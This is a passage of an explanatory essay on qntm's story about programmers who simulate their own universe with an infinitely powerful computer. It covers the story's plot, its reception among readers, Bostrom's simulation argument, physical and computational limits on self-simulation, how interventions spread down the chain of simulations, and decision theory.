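# qntm's "I Don't Know, Timmy, Being God Is a Big Responsibility" and nested simulations

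## The story, its author and its readers

"I Don't Know, Timmy, Being God Is a Big Responsibility" is a short science fiction story by Sam Hughes, a British programmer who writes under the name qntm. Two colleagues use an infinitely powerful computer to simulate their own universe, see themselves in the simulation, and find out that somebody is simulating them too. qntm put the story on his website in 2007. Philosophers had by then spent several years discussing whether we might live in a simulation, mainly as a question about probabilities, whereas qntm's characters settle it with an experiment.

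Penguin Random House, which publishes his novel *There Is No Antimemetics Division*, describes qntm as a writer and software developer whose preferred technique is to take an interesting hypothetical and "drive it to breaking point and far beyond". Law (2026) reviewed the novel in *There Is No Anti Memetics Division* and dismissed this phrase as bloviating, but liked most of the book and noted that it had made the longlist for the Hugo, a major science fiction award. The phrase seems fair enough as a description of the Timmy story, which has one large invention, the computer, and most of the plot follows from it by steps a reader can check.

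qntm republished the story in November 2022 in his self-published collection *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories*. FantLab's catalogue entry for the hardcover lists it as the eighth of ten stories and nine pages long.

qntm has probably rewritten the text at some point. Readers who discussed the story in 2010 took the machine to be a quantum computer, and one of them objected that real quantum computers have nothing like infinite power. In the version that Hasnain (2024), in *I Don't Know, Timmy, Being God Is a Big Responsibility*, quoted when sharing a link to the story, "quantum computing" is only what the project tells outsiders. The narrator adds that quantum computers already exist and are merely faster computers. That passage answers the 2010 objection so neatly that a revision is the likeliest explanation. It is not proof, since a hasty reader could have mistaken the cover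 for the real thing.

### The plot

The 2024 text opens with Tim in his raincoat, one foot out of the door, leaving for the weekend. Someone asks whether he wants a bar of gold. He does, and he stops and tries to decide how seriously to take the offer.

The fullest account of what happens after that comes from readers, who retold the plot and argued over it in *I just realised that infinite processing power creates a weird moral dilema*. This was part of a June 2010 discussion of fiction about simulation on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and philosophy. The readers disagreed about a good deal but agreed on the main events of the plot.

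The machine has infinite processing power, so it finishes any calculation instantly, however long. The programmers use it to simulate a universe with the physical laws of their own world, from the Big Bang to the present day. An ordinary computer could not feasibly simulate those billions of years of history.

The simulated universe turns out to contain the same Earth, laboratory and machine, and the same two programmers running their own simulation. The programmers open what one commenter called a window into the simulated world and can watch themselves through it.

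The programmers can also change the simulated world. When they make a black cube there, a black cube appears in their own world, because someone in the world above has done the same thing. The people on the screen have also just made a cube in the world below them.

Tim's colleague is less surprised than he is. Goodreads' *I Don't Know Timmy, Being God is a Big Responsibility Quotes* reproduces a speech in which the colleague reminds Tim of a paper on this subject, which Tim was given last year and perhaps never read. The colleague explains that there are infinitely many simulators further down, all identical, and that each "believes itself to be the top layer", so their own world was always more likely to be somewhere in the sequence than at the top.

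The machine is still running. The people in the level above have so far done everything the programmers have done, so if the programmers switch off their machine, the people above may be about to switch off theirs. Readers have argued both for and against switching it off. The programmers appear to leave it on. One commenter complained that they "just let it sit there", where an accident could destroy it.

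The title is funny because it describes being God in the words an adult might use to tell a small boy about owning a puppy, when the responsibility is for a universe and everyone in it. The two gods also have little reason to feel grand, because they depend on two identical gods who know no more than they do.

### Levels, the chain and determinism

The *chain* is the whole series of worlds, and a *level* is one world in it. Level 0, the top level, is the world that nobody in the chain simulates. Each level *n* simulates level *n* + 1, so a deeper level has a higher number. The chain has no bottom level.

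A world is *deterministic* if its laws and starting state fix everything that happens in it. For example, if you start at 3 and double at every step, the fifth number is always 48. Suppose level 0 is deterministic and its people simulate a world with the same laws and the same starting state. Level 1 then has the same history as level 0, which is why the programmers see themselves on their own screen. That history includes building the machine and deciding to simulate a universe, so level 1 produces a level 2, and the same reasoning applies at every level after that. One exact simulation is therefore enough to create an infinite chain, provided that such a simulation is possible at all.

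The cube is the first event that breaks the pattern. Up to that moment the people at every level are in the same state, so they all make the same choice and place a cube one level down. For the first four levels the results are these:

| Level | Who simulates it | What its programmers do | What they then see in their own room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody in the chain | Place a cube in level 1 | No cube |
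| 1 | Level 0 | Place a cube in level 2 | A cube |
| 2 | Level 1 | Place a cube in level 3 | A cube |
| 3 | Level 2 | Place a cube in level 4 | A cube |

The programmers in the story see a cube, so they are not at level 0, but they cannot tell from it which other level they are on. An empty room would have been weaker evidence, because it would have shown only that nobody above had placed a cube. Somebody above could still have been watching. One of the LessWrong commenters allowed for this and supposed that different worlds might exist above the chain.

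The same commenter worked through the timing with invented dates. In the example, every level switches on its machine on 1 January 2020 by its own calendar. About a day later in level 0, the simulation is passing through level 1's year 2019. The people in level 1 don't know that anyone is simulating them, and their lives are identical to those of their counterparts in level 0 at the same date. The two sets of people begin to differ only when level 0 opens its window on 3 January. From then on, there is one version of everybody in level 0 and another version, repeated without end, in all the levels below. The commenter concluded that before the split, each person and their counterparts were one person. That claim matters a great deal once somebody proposes to switch the machine off.

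Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion read the story differently, thinking that the levels differ slightly at first and drift, level by level, towards a stable arrangement in which each world matches the next. Someone replied that the drift is only a hypothesis one of the characters puts forward, and that it could not happen in a deterministic world run from the same Big Bang. Both readings have some basis. The levels should be identical from the start if nobody interferes, but with interference they cannot all be identical, because level 0 has no cube. It is unclear what becomes of that first difference further down.

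### The simulation argument

The colleague's remark about the odds is close to an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. Nautilus' *Virtual Reality Poses the Same Riddles as the Cosmic Multiverse* gives the version most people know, that once virtual humans outnumber real ones, any given person should conclude that they are virtual. Bostrom himself concluded only that either civilisations almost never run many simulations of people like their ancestors, perhaps because they die out first or don't want to, or we are almost certainly in such a simulation.

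The mathematics is a matter of counting. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that later become able to simulate their ancestors, and let *N* be the average number of such simulations that each of these goes on to run. For every history that nobody simulates there are then, on average, *fN* simulated ones. If all the histories hold about the same number of people, the fraction of people like us who live in simulations is

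*fN* / (*fN* + 1).

If one civilisation in a hundred gets that far and each of those runs a thousand simulations, *fN* is 10 and the fraction is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The fraction is low only if *fN* is small. Bostrom adds a principle of indifference, under which someone who cannot tell which kind of history they are in should set their confidence that they are simulated equal to the fraction.

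In the story the count is simpler, because each level runs one simulation. If the chain stopped at level 3, three of the four worlds would be simulated. If it stopped at level *k*, the fraction would be *k*/(*k* + 1), which approaches 1 as *k* grows. This is presumably what the colleague means by an exceedingly good chance. The calculation can't be done directly for an endless chain, because infinitely many levels can't all have the same probability and add up to one. Using the limit of the fraction as finite chains get longer is reasonable, but it is an extra assumption.

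The story departs from Bostrom in two ways. First, his simulators are the distant descendants of the people they simulate, with far better technology, whereas qntm's are the same people on the same afternoon. The usual ways to avoid Bostrom's conclusion therefore fail. We can hope that civilisations like ours never run such simulations, but Tim and his colleague have just run one. Second, Bostrom's argument yields a degree of confidence and no way to check it, but the cube gives the characters a check, so they hardly need the argument once it appears.

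### Readers

Little has been written about the story, and nearly all of it is by readers for other readers. The story does not seem to have become a standard example in academic work on simulation.

The LessWrong discussion is still the most searching response to the story. It began with praise ("That's well done") and moved straight to problems with the physics. The commenter who raised the point about quantum computers also said that the laws of nature, as we understand them, contain real randomness, so a second run from the same start might not give the same result. He compared the story unfavourably with *Blindsight*, Peter Watts's 2006 novel about first contact, in which he found no central premise that is impossible in our universe. Someone replied that the story was fiction.

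Other readers accepted the premises and asked what would happen if two groups built such machines independently, or if the programmers ran the simulation to its end. One reader used the machine to pose a moral problem that is not in the plot. A program that ran every possible program would create every possible world in a second, including all those in which people are being tortured, and most people would think it wrong to run it. The reader asked whether it would still be wrong if the machine only looked up the results in an infinitely large table. Another reader considered the story the reverse of Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, because many histories converge on a single future in the novel, while one history splits into many in the story.

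Reviewers of the 2022 collection have responded favourably but written mostly about its other stories. Their usual favourite is "Lena", written as an encyclopaedia article about the first human brain scan that a computer can run. Eden (2023), in *Book Review*, singled out the book's questions about uploading a brain, such as whether one could lose the rights to one's own. *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories*, a review on the blog Call to Reason, discusses five of the stories by name, but not "I Don't Know, Timmy". A reader whose 2025 review appears on Bookclubs' *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories* lists three favourites, and it is not among them either.

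Some readers have praised the story. DigitalRaven, in *Big ideas told well*, found some of the pieces too short for tension, but named "Timmy" as one of three that would each justify the price of the book. The blurb on AbeBooks' *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories* also lists it among three highlights. On Goodreads, the story has its own page and averages 4.13 out of 5 from 304 ratings. alexwlchan, in *Valuable Humans in Transit*, enjoyed that every story in the book at some point breaks an expectation about how reality works, and the cube in "Timmy" is as clear an example of that as any qntm has written.

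Sean Musely, who posts on YouTube as Spumwack, turned the story into a short animated film called *The Infinite Computer*. According to Pick's *Watch This Clever Sci-Fi Short on Infinite Parallel Realities*, Timothy Adams has built the computer to revolutionise mathematics, and a programmer at his company borrows it to simulate the Big Bang. She runs the simulation infinitely many times, with minute changes each time, until she has a universe identical to her own. In the plot as the LessWrong readers understood it, the laws and starting conditions are instead right from the outset. The film's version at least makes it clear how someone could find the right universe without knowing beforehand exactly how their own began.

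## Whether a universe can contain an exact simulation of itself

The machine in the story has to hold a complete universe, including a copy of the machine. It must first run that universe far faster than real time, because billions of years have to pass in it before the programmers can see themselves, and then keep pace with real time. Pick describes both stages in the film, whose programmer fast-forwards from the Big Bang to the present day and then watches herself in real time. Whether any machine could do this depends mostly on whether it is finite.

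### Counting bits

Suppose a complete description of a world at one moment takes *N* bits, each either 0 or 1. The world then has 2ᴺ possible states. The machine is only part of the world, which also contains the programmers, so its memory has fewer bits, *M*, and only 2ᴹ possible states. To be able to represent every state of the world, the machine would need a different memory state for each, and it has too few. If the world has 10 bits and the machine has 6, then 1,024 world states have to share 64 memory states, so at least one memory state has to stand for 16 or more world states.

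Compression can shorten the description of some states, such as a million zeros in a row. But there are only 2ᴺ − 1 descriptions shorter than *N* bits, one fewer than the number of states, so at least one state has no shorter description. Fewer than one in 500 states can be shortened by ten bits or more.

This argument only rules out a machine that could represent any state its world might be in, but the programmers need to copy only one history. If their world is deterministic and began in a simple state, then the laws, the starting state and the number of steps since the start completely describe the present, and that description might be short enough for a small machine to store. However, the programmers want to look at the result, and the obvious way to compute it requires enough memory to hold the whole state at each step.

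Aaronson, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, used the size limit against Bostrom's argument. Our descendants' computers must fit inside our universe, so the universes they simulate will presumably be smaller than ours, with fewer bits and fewer operations. Neukart, Indset and colleagues, in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*, applied the same limit to a chain of simulations. If every level has the same laws and every computer is smaller than its universe, the resources run out and the simulations further down stop. For example, if each machine could hold a world half the size of its own, a world of a million bits would have room for about twenty levels below it. The physicist Seth Lloyd, quoted in *The Quantum computing basis of a Universe simulator* (2010), wrote that a quantum computer simulating the universe would need exactly as many quantum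 bits as the universe has. That machine would take up the whole universe, leaving no room for observers outside it.

### An infinite store

The counting argument fails if the store is infinite, because part of an infinite set can be as large as the whole. For example, the even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, but pairing 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on gives every whole number its own even partner, with no even numbers left over.

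To turn this into a machine, suppose the world is an endless row of numbered cells and the even-numbered ones are the machine's memory. Cell 2 holds a copy of cell 1, cell 4 a copy of cell 2, cell 6 a copy of cell 3, and so on. The memory then contains a copy of the entire row, including the memory itself. Level 1 is in cells 2, 4, 6 and so on, level 2 is in cells 4, 8, 12 and so on, and cell *k* of level *n* is in cell 2ⁿ*k* of the original row. If cell 3 holds a 1, so do cells 6, 12, 24 and so on. The odd-numbered cells can hold anything, and their contents determine the rest.

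So a universe can contain an exact copy of itself, or an endless chain of such copies, without contradiction. This requires a machine with unlimited storage that fits in a laboratory. The machine must also be infinitely fast, because every change in cell 3 has to reach infinitely many other cells at once.

### Programs that contain their own description

A finite machine can still do more than the counting argument suggests. A program that tries to quote itself seems to need a quotation inside the quotation, and so on forever. The way out is to use one piece of text twice, as an instruction and as the material the instruction applies to. Anyone who obeys the following line will write out the line itself:

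Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, his second recursion theorem, in 1938. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states it, for any total computable function *f* there is a program *e* that computes the same thing as the program *f*(*e*). Here *f* is any mechanical procedure that takes the text of a program, always finishes, and returns the text of a program. The program *e* is a fixed point of *f* in its behaviour, meaning that *f* may change its text but not what it computes.

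To prove this, let *h*(*x*), for any program *x*, be the text of a program that first runs *x* on the text of *x* and then runs whatever program comes out. Writing down *h*(*x*) is mechanical, so some program *v* applies *h* and then *f* to its input. Let *e* be *h*(*v*). By definition, *e* first runs *v* on the text of *v*, which produces *f*(*h*(*v*)), or *f*(*e*), and then runs that program. So *e* and *f*(*e*) do the same thing.

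A programmer can therefore include the instruction "take my own text and do the following with it" in any program, and a finite program that does so will exist.

### Wolpert's self-simulating universe

In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute used the theorem to prove that a universe can simulate itself. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* in November 2025.

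The universe in the proof consists of a computer and its surroundings. Time passes in discrete steps, and the laws are deterministic and computable. The surroundings have finitely many possible states. The computer can run any program, and its memory is finite at every moment but can always grow.

The state of the universe *t* steps after the start depends on the initial state of the surroundings, *w*, and on the computer's initial program, *p*. We can write this state as *g*(*t*, *w*, *p*). Self-simulation needs a program *p* that reads *w* and outputs *g*(*t*, *w*, *p*). The recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists for every *t*, even though every change to the program also changes the state it must calculate, and the proof shows how to construct it. For a given *t*, the same program works for every *w*, and its output includes the computer's own state at time *t*, partway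 through the calculation.

Wolpert also proved that the computer can finish describing the universe at time *t* only after *t* has passed. If it had finished by *t*, its memory at *t* would consist of a description of its surroundings and a description of that same memory. The memory would then have to be longer than itself, which is impossible for a finite string. The delay also explains why the counting argument doesn't rule out Wolpert's result, because by the time the computer finishes, its memory is larger than the memory it describes. Somebody watching the simulation would see it fall behind the real world.

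Some of the methods that satisfy the theorem are fairly simple. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer saves the initial state of its surroundings, only counts until time *t*, and then calculates the state of its surroundings at *t*. Its own state at *t* is easy to record because it has only been counting. Wolpert calls this a mild kind of cheating, and gives a variant that keeps computing throughout and produces past states in the right order, each after a delay. A universe may therefore count as simulating itself if it contains a computer that reconstructs the recent past, including the computer's own.

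The programmers in the story see themselves in real time, which no computer of Wolpert's kind could show them. An infinite memory removes the obstacle, because an endless string can contain itself and something more, as the row of cells does. Wolpert considers such a string but rejects it because a computer can't write infinitely many symbols in a finite number of steps. The story's machine can write them all because it finishes any calculation instantly.

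Wolpert writes of an infinite regress of copies, nested like dolls, but an infinite chain needs machines with no delay. If the machines work through history step by step, only finitely many levels can be running at any one time. Suppose that the programmers at every level switch on their machine at noon by their own clocks, and that each simulation runs an hour behind the world that contains it. At 5 p.m. in level 0, the screen shows level 1 at 4 p.m. The screen in level 1 shows level 2 at 3 p.m., and so on down to level 5, where it is noon and the programmers are just switching on their machine. There is no level 6 yet.

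A machine that simulated its own world's future would raise a different problem, which even infinite computing power doesn't solve. In *The quantum computer that knows all*, Aaronson compared it to the grandfather paradox of time travel, because nature would have to find a fixed point in which people see their own future and act on what they see. Suppose the screen shows Tim one minute in the future, and he decides to raise his left hand if it shows him raising his right, and to raise his right hand otherwise. Then whatever the screen shows will be wrong. The programmers avoid this problem by not running the simulation past the present.

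Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets the assumptions, and the one about computable laws is in dispute. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that a complete physics would include truths that no algorithm can reach, so our universe is "definitely not a simulation". *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that undecidable questions limit what we can know about the universe, and that ruling out a simulation would require showing that nature must solve such a question to get from one state to the next. The reply seems right. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, the next step is easy to work out, though no general method can tell whether a given pattern will eventually die out. Aaronson adds that even uncomputable physics wouldn't settle the matter, because the simulators' universe might be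 uncomputable too. In the story, every level has the same laws, so if one level were uncomputable, they all would be.

### Quantum computers and quantum chance

The objection that readers raised in 2010 about quantum computers can be stated precisely. A computer solves a problem in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Every problem that a quantum computer can reliably solve in polynomial time is in PSPACE, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An ordinary computer can calculate the probability of a quantum computer's answer by going through the enormous number of possible paths through the calculation one at a time, adding each path's contribution to a running total. Quantum computers are far from infinitely powerful, though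 they are much faster than ordinary computers at some tasks, such as factoring large numbers.

One reader answered that the characters' quantum computers are infinitely powerful because their simulators' computers are, and so on up the chain. That can't be the whole explanation, since level 0 doesn't get its laws from anyone in the chain. Another reader suggested that the characters had recently made discoveries that changed their understanding of physics, which fits the later text better.

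The 2010 objection about randomness is harder to answer. If each of 300 atoms may or may not decay in the next hour, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible outcomes, and a rerun that left the decays to chance would almost certainly produce a different one. Wolpert's framework can handle chance by giving the world an endless list of random bits to use as it runs. But an exact copy needs the same list, and the programmers could at best record the part their world has already used.

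One LessWrong reader replied that the programmers don't need to single out their own world. A machine with infinite speed and storage can follow every outcome, so they only need to pick out a set of worlds that includes their own. To affect their world, they would first build a pattern too intricate to arise by accident, such as a few terabytes of data written in iron atoms. They would then program the machine to put an object wherever that pattern occurs. The reader admitted that the object would also appear in other worlds and elsewhere in the same world.

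Quantum randomness is much less of an obstacle to an exact simulation under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every outcome occurs. The complete set of outcomes is then deterministic, so level 1 could match level 0 as a whole. But level 1 would be a vast collection of worlds, and a programmer who picked one to watch might see it diverge from their own room a moment later.

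### The energy bill

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, calculated how much energy simulators with our physics would need. He started from the holographic principle, which limits the information a region can hold according to its surface area. Erasing a bit also takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on the temperature. Vazza used 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

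| What the simulators copy | Smallest detail | Information | Energy needed to encode it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ erg |
| The Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | about 3 × 10⁵⁹ erg |
| The Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4.3 × 10³⁵ erg |

The visible universe contains only about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ erg, and the full copy would need some 10³⁰ times that. A full copy of the Earth would use up the mass of a globular cluster, a ball of hundreds of thousands of stars, and then roughly the same again at every step. The low-resolution Earth leaves out any detail too fine to affect the neutrinos that physicists detect after the particles cross the planet. It needs only the energy the Sun gives off in two minutes, but it would be hopelessly slow, because even a black hole working as the fastest possible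 computer would take between 4.2 × 10¹³ and 3.0 × 10¹⁵ seconds (about 1.3 million to 95 million years) to simulate one second. Vazza converts the lower figure to 14 million years, apparently a slip by a factor of ten that doesn't affect the conclusion. Quantum computers wouldn't help, because the limits apply to any device.

Letting each level be smaller than the last would not help much either. Even if every machine could hold half as many bits as its universe, a chain starting with 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits would be down to a single bit after about 413 levels.

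Edge and Brown (2026) argued in a commentary on Vazza's paper, and for general readers in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, that the result applies only to simulators who share our physics. Vazza's paper allows for this. Vazza tested a million random sets of physical constants and found some that would let simulators run the low-resolution Earth in real time on roughly the output of a power station, though those constants differed from ours by orders of magnitude. Edge and Brown also point out that Bostrom never proposed simulating everything. His simulators need only give people convincing experiences, and can fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks. Vazza stood by the result in an April 2026 post.

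Neither reply works for the story. Every level has the same laws, so if level 1 had our physics, level 0 would have it too and could not run level 1. Filling in detail on demand fails because Bostrom made an exception for devices that people build to exploit microscopic events and whose results they can check. The programmers' machine is such a device, and they are looking at its screen. The story therefore needs physics that differs from ours, is the same at every level, sets no limit on a machine's storage or speed, and still produces two ordinary people in a laboratory.

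## What happens when one level interferes with the next

We assume that the programmers have their impossible machine and that every level is deterministic, with the same laws and the same starting state. We also assume that the clocks are aligned, so that at noon in any level the screen shows noon in the level below. In each *round*, the programmers look at their own room and at the screen, choose an intervention, and make it one level down. All the levels have had the same history until the first round, so all the programmers make the same first choice, a black cube.

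The cube appears in every level except level 0. Anyone who sees one knows that they are being simulated, because the simulated world on their own screen serves as a control. It obeyed the same laws as their world and contained no cube until they put one there. The laws alone don't produce cubes, so somebody outside must have placed the one in their room.

The people in level 0 can also tell from their empty room that they are at the top of the chain, because people in a level above with the same history would have placed a cube there. A world with a different history could still be simulating theirs.

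In 2010, a LessWrong reader suggested that the chain may have no top level and be endless in both directions. Every room would then contain a cube, and levels that began identical would stay identical. In a chain with a top, every later difference between the levels arises because the top level's room has no cube.

### Round by round

After round 1, the programmers in level 0 have seen something nobody else has, so they may act differently in round 2. The programmers in all the other levels have seen the same cube and still agree with one another, so level 1 may receive something in round 2 that levels 2, 3 and 4 do not. In round 3, level 1's programmers may act on it, which would set level 2 apart, and so on down the levels.

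For example, suppose the programmers at every level follow the rule of making the number of cubes in the room below one greater than the number in their own. The rooms then contain these numbers of cubes:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
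| After round 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

After round 3, someone who finds two cubes can work out that they are in level 2, but someone who finds three can't tell whether they are in level 3 or level 3,000.

Under any other rule the programmers might follow, levels *t* and below are likewise still identical to one another after *t* rounds. All the levels start out identical. If levels *t* − 1 and below are still identical after *t* − 1 rounds, then in round *t* levels *t* and below all have the same past, and so do the levels directly above them. They therefore all receive the same intervention and remain identical. After *t* rounds, the endless chain thus contains at most *t* + 1 different worlds. At one round a minute, level 558 would stay identical to the levels below it for more than nine hours.

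The levels don't have to separate. If the people in level 0 ignore their empty room and send down whatever everyone else is sending, all the other levels stay identical. One reader imagined them instead sending a note to tell the people in level 1 which level they were in, and thought that level 1 could verify it because no other level would get one. That is true only if the programmers in the other levels are honest. If they all sent the same note as a prank, every level from 1 down would have one, and the note wouldn't tell the people in level 1 where they were. The people in level 1 can check for this on their screen. If they have a note and the people below them don't, they are in level 1.

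Another reader pointed out that the programmers can reach every level below them, because the machine in level 1, with level 2 inside it, is part of what level 0 simulates. They can therefore number the whole chain in a single round. If the programmers at every level leave one note in each world below them, level 3 gets three notes and level *n* gets *n*, so people can find their level by counting the notes. Differences spread at one level per round only if the programmers change only the next world down.

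### Whether the chain settles down

One of the characters guesses that successive worlds differ at first and then settle into a stable form. This could happen only if the people of one level can give the next a different starting state. Let *x*ₙ be the starting state of level *n*. If the laws are always the same, *x*ₙ fixes everything that happens in level *n*, including which starting state its people choose for the level below. So there is a single rule *f* such that

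*x*ₙ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₙ).

If people always copy their own starting state exactly, then *f*(*x*) = *x*, so the chain is at a fixed point from level 0 onwards.

For other rules, whether the chain must eventually repeat depends on how many starting states are possible. If there are only *M*, at least two of the first *M* + 1 levels must have the same starting state. The same state always leads to the same successor, so the chain then repeats in a cycle. A fixed point is a cycle of length one. With infinitely many possible states, the chain may never repeat.

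A version of the cube rule can produce all of these results. Suppose each team starts the next world with one more cube than its own world started with. If there is no limit, the levels have 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no two are alike. If the limit is three and a team that finds three cubes passes on three, the sequence is 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, which reaches a fixed point. If that team passes on none instead, the sequence repeats 0, 1, 2, 3 in a cycle of four.

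A cycle of two is just as easy to make. If each team plants a marker in the next world's starting state only when it found none in its own, worlds with and without a marker will alternate forever. The chain can't settle because this rule has no fixed point.

One reader in 2010 saw that a chain could end in a cycle, and another was convinced that it would never converge. The second reader was too confident, but the story doesn't give enough support for the character's guess either. If *f* were chosen at random from all possible rules for a million states, the chain would pass through an average of about 1,250 different worlds before its first repeat. The chance that it had reached a fixed point would be only about 1 in 800. Real programmers would not choose at random, and if they tried to copy their own world, a fixed point would be much more likely.

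The chain is certain to converge if each step reduces differences by a fixed proportion. Suppose a world were just a number, and each team halved its own number and added 5 to get the next world's number. A chain starting from 0 would continue 5, 7.5, 8.75 and approach 10, as would a chain starting from any other number. But it would never reach 10, so no two levels would be exactly the same. In the speech that Goodreads reproduces, Tim's colleague describes the simulators below as identical, which requires an actual fixed point. The programmer in the film that Pick describes finds one by trial and error instead of waiting for her chain to converge.

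People at a fixed point still can't infer that the world above is like theirs, because different worlds can produce the same world below them. With a limit of three cubes, a world with two and a world with three both produce a world with three. If the story's chain did settle gradually, its top level could be very different from the world the programmers know, as one reader feared. The cube is some evidence against this, because it arrived just as the programmers were making one. The people above them are therefore probably very similar to them.

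Interventions during a world's history are less disruptive than changes to its starting state, because they take effect later. If all the levels start alike and programmers can intervene only in the level directly below their own, levels 1,000 and 1,001 must match for the first 1,000 rounds, whatever the programmers do. Deeper neighbouring levels match for longer, so the chain settles in this limited sense.

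The levels can still end up different. Suppose that in every round the programmers make sure the room below has a marker exactly when their own room doesn't. After three rounds, levels 1 and 3 have a marker, levels 0 and 2 don't, and these four levels stay that way. Each further round adds one level to this alternating pattern, while all the deeper levels switch back and forth together.

### Two machines

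If two groups built such machines independently, every world would run two simulations. The chain would become a tree, with two worlds one level down, four at the second level and 1,024 at the tenth.

If only the owners of machine A place a cube, anyone who sees a cube knows they are in an A-world. An empty room no longer shows that the people in it are at the top, because B-worlds have empty rooms too. The groups could avoid this by using different objects, say a cube and a ball. Everybody below the top would then learn one letter of their position in round 1, and could learn another in each later round if the people above passed on what they knew. After three rounds, someone might know they were in an A-world inside a B-world inside another B-world.

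The worlds in a tree can therefore separate much faster. Ten rounds produce at most 11 different worlds in a chain, but up to 2,047 in a tree. The reader who described the tree also found that people can prevent this by always doing the same thing to both of their simulations, which keeps the worlds at each step identical and makes the tree behave like a chain.

### Running the simulation ahead

Some readers thought running the simulation to its end would be safer than leaving it at the present. Others replied that the programmers would then lose control over their own world, since they have that control only because the people above them do the same things at the same moment.

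Suppose the people in level 558 run level 559 to its end in an instant. The people in level 557 are doing the same to level 558, so the rest of level 558's history, perhaps billions of years, takes place within one instant of level 557's time. From level 558's point of view, the people in level 557 have frozen and have no chance to intervene.

The people in level 558 could start a fresh simulation and bring it up to the present, but what they did to it would not also happen to them. Their own simulators, who are no longer keeping pace with them, might start a fresh simulation too, but level 558 would not be in it because, as one reader remarked, its people can't be inside two simulations at once.

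The fresh world would not match theirs anyway. A rerun from the Big Bang contains only what the laws of physics produce, so it would lack the cube inserted from the level above. When its programmers reached the day of the test, their simulators would be fast-forwarding past it. The programmers would find their room empty and wrongly conclude that they were at the top level. The test in round 1 is reliable only if the simulators stop at the right moment and intervene.

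Acting on a view of the future leads to the same paradox as Tim's plan to raise the other hand. A commenter on Aaronson's post about *Devs*, a television series in which a computer shows the future, proposed a version with a light that comes on if and only if the forecast shows it off. In the story's chain, the forecast would come from the level below, where people with the same past would be doing the same test. Each level's light would have to be the opposite of the next one's, and there is no bottom level from which to work out the answer. Alternating between on and off would meet that requirement, but levels with identical pasts must do the same thing, so the lights can't alternate. The cubes cause no such problem because each intervention depends only on earlier events.

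### The odds of being at the top

Before the test, the programmers at every level have the same evidence. If the chain has *N* levels, they can reasonably give each level a probability of 1/*N*, so the chance of being at the top tends to zero as *N* grows. The chance falls much faster in a tree, because each level has twice as many worlds as the one above it.

Infinitely many levels can't be equally probable, but they can have unequal probabilities that add up to one, such as 1/2 for level 0, 1/4 for level 1, 1/8 for level 2 and so on. The programmers would then have an even chance of being at the top, and the colleague's "exceedingly good chance" of being further down would disappear. The objection is that nothing the programmers know favours the top.

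Bostrom deliberately set infinite worlds aside in his paper. He later suggested calculating the fraction of observers who are simulated within a sphere of space, and taking the limit as the sphere grows. The same method, applied to longer and longer parts of the chain, gives the top level a probability of zero. The order of counting doesn't affect this result, because there is only one top level, but it does affect some others. For example, half of the levels have even numbers if we count them in order, but only a third do if we count two odd levels for every even one, even though both orders eventually include every level. The method also gives every individual level a probability of zero, although the programmers are certain to be in one of them.

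Equal odds are easier to defend here than in Bostrom's argument, because his simulated people are only broadly like us and may differ in details such as which books they own. But the calculation assumes that the chain exists, so it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to build one. Once the programmers have done the test, the probability that they are at the top falls to zero if they see a cube and rises to one if they don't, so the equal odds no longer apply.

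The world at the top of a chain of simulations may itself be simulated. Programmers can build a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs, in which code at any level can break out into the level above. The tower seems endless because the computer creates each level only when the code enters it. Similarly, someone who climbed out of a tower of simulated worlds could not be sure that the world they reached had existed before they arrived.

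## What the simulators owe to the worlds below them

When Tim and his colleague make a cube in their simulation, a cube appears beside them. The same would happen with a bomb or a cure for cancer. The people in the level above are exact copies of the programmers in the same situation, so they make the same choices and do to the programmers whatever the programmers do to the level below. The programmers would rather be helped than harmed, and they want their world to keep running, so they should be kind to the level below and leave the machine on.

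The last step is the doubtful one, because the programmers can affect the worlds below them but not the people above them. Their kindness to the world below would be evidence that the people above will treat them well, but it wouldn't cause that treatment. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to be kind.

### A gift that costs 1

Suppose the giver of a gift loses 1 unit of value and the receiver gains 100. People at every level decide simultaneously whether to give, before they know which level they are on or whether they will receive a gift.

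| | Level 0 | Every other level |
|---|---|---|
| All levels give | −1 | 99 |
| No level gives | 0 | 0 |

In *causal decision theory*, one should choose the act with the best effects. A causal decision theorist reasons that the people above either are sending a gift or are not. If they are, she gets 100 by keeping her own gift and 99 by giving it. If they aren't, she gets 0 by keeping it and −1 by giving it. Keeping it is better by 1 in both cases, so she keeps it.

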